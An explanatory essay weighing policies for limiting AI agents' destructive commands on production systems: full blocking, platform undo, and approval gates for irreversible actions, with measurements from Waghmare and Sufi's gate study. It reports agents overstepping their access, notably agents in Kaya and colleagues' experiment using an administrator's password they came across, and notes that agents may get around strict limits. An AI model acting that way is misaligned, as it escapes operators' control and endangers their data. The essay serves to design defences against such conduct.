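Some operators don't let agents run any destructive commands. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. Obsidian Security argues that a development agent's credential should not allow writes to production. As a second safeguard, a fixed program should work out which server each command will reach and refuse destructive commands aimed at production. In this view, an alarm about a deleted table is useless because the table is already gone.

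Blocking is the safest policy for a team that has never tested its backups. But the argument against relying on alarms assumes that a deletion is irreversible, and a tested backup can make it reversible. Obsidian Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, accepts that agents doing operational repairs may need production access. Strict limits can slow those repairs, and agents may get around them. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents that lacked permission for a requested change sometimes used an administrator's password they had come across. Operators can reply that this is a reason to remove the password, and that a slower repair is better than a lost database.

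Platforms such as Railway aim to make every action reversible. Abdelwahab summarises the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The best argument for it is that a platform can add a hold once and protect every customer, including those who choose the wrong token, whereas permissions work only if each customer sets them correctly. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents in general, saving the affected state before every destructive action so that nothing within the system's control is irreversible.

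Undo cannot reverse much of the harm, because actions such as sending an email or making a payment have effects outside the system's control. It also doesn't help customers during the outage. And it is only as reliable as the least protected route for issuing commands, which for Railway was the API that PocketOS's agent used. Platforms can close such a gap for everyone at once, as Railway did. Even so, Abdelwahab recommends tokens whose permissions match the task, so Railway does not rely on undo alone.

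Others would block only actions that cannot be undone. *Parallax* also fits this group because it calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect the outside world. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before an action runs so that the approver can inspect them. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that requests approval based on their scale and treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible.

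This approach depends on classifying commands correctly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own ratings of 481 tools. Relying on the labels would have let 20 tools run without approval that they had rated as needing it, and stopped 41 that they had rated as not needing it. Both the labels and the ratings may contain errors. A cautious default prevents some of the harm from misclassification, but it also brings back the interruptions that this approach is meant to remove.

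The evidence on interruptions is discouraging so far. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs from two general benchmarks. In 1,209 harmless runs, their gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguished reading from writing. Saving copies of files beforehand removed just one of those prompts. The gate stopped all 29 attack actions that the researchers could identify, while the simple rule stopped 18, but the whole difference came from the gate treating web visits as possible leaks.

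The runs did not come from database administration, and the gate also prompted for changes that a company could compensate for. A company with good backups whose agent mostly edits rows might see far fewer prompts, but nobody has measured this.

Blocking only irreversible commands is still the most defensible of the three policies, because only it treats correcting an address differently from opening a network. It requires a company to know which of its commands are reversible, and many companies don't. A company that doesn't know should start with Grigorev's rule and exempt one type of command at a time, after testing detection and recovery for that type.

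An exception should also end when its conditions no longer hold. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an action classed as reversible only because of a saved copy returns to its stricter class if the system cannot confirm the copy. A company can do the same for a database by scheduling a job that revokes the agent's `DELETE` permission whenever the nightly restore test fails.
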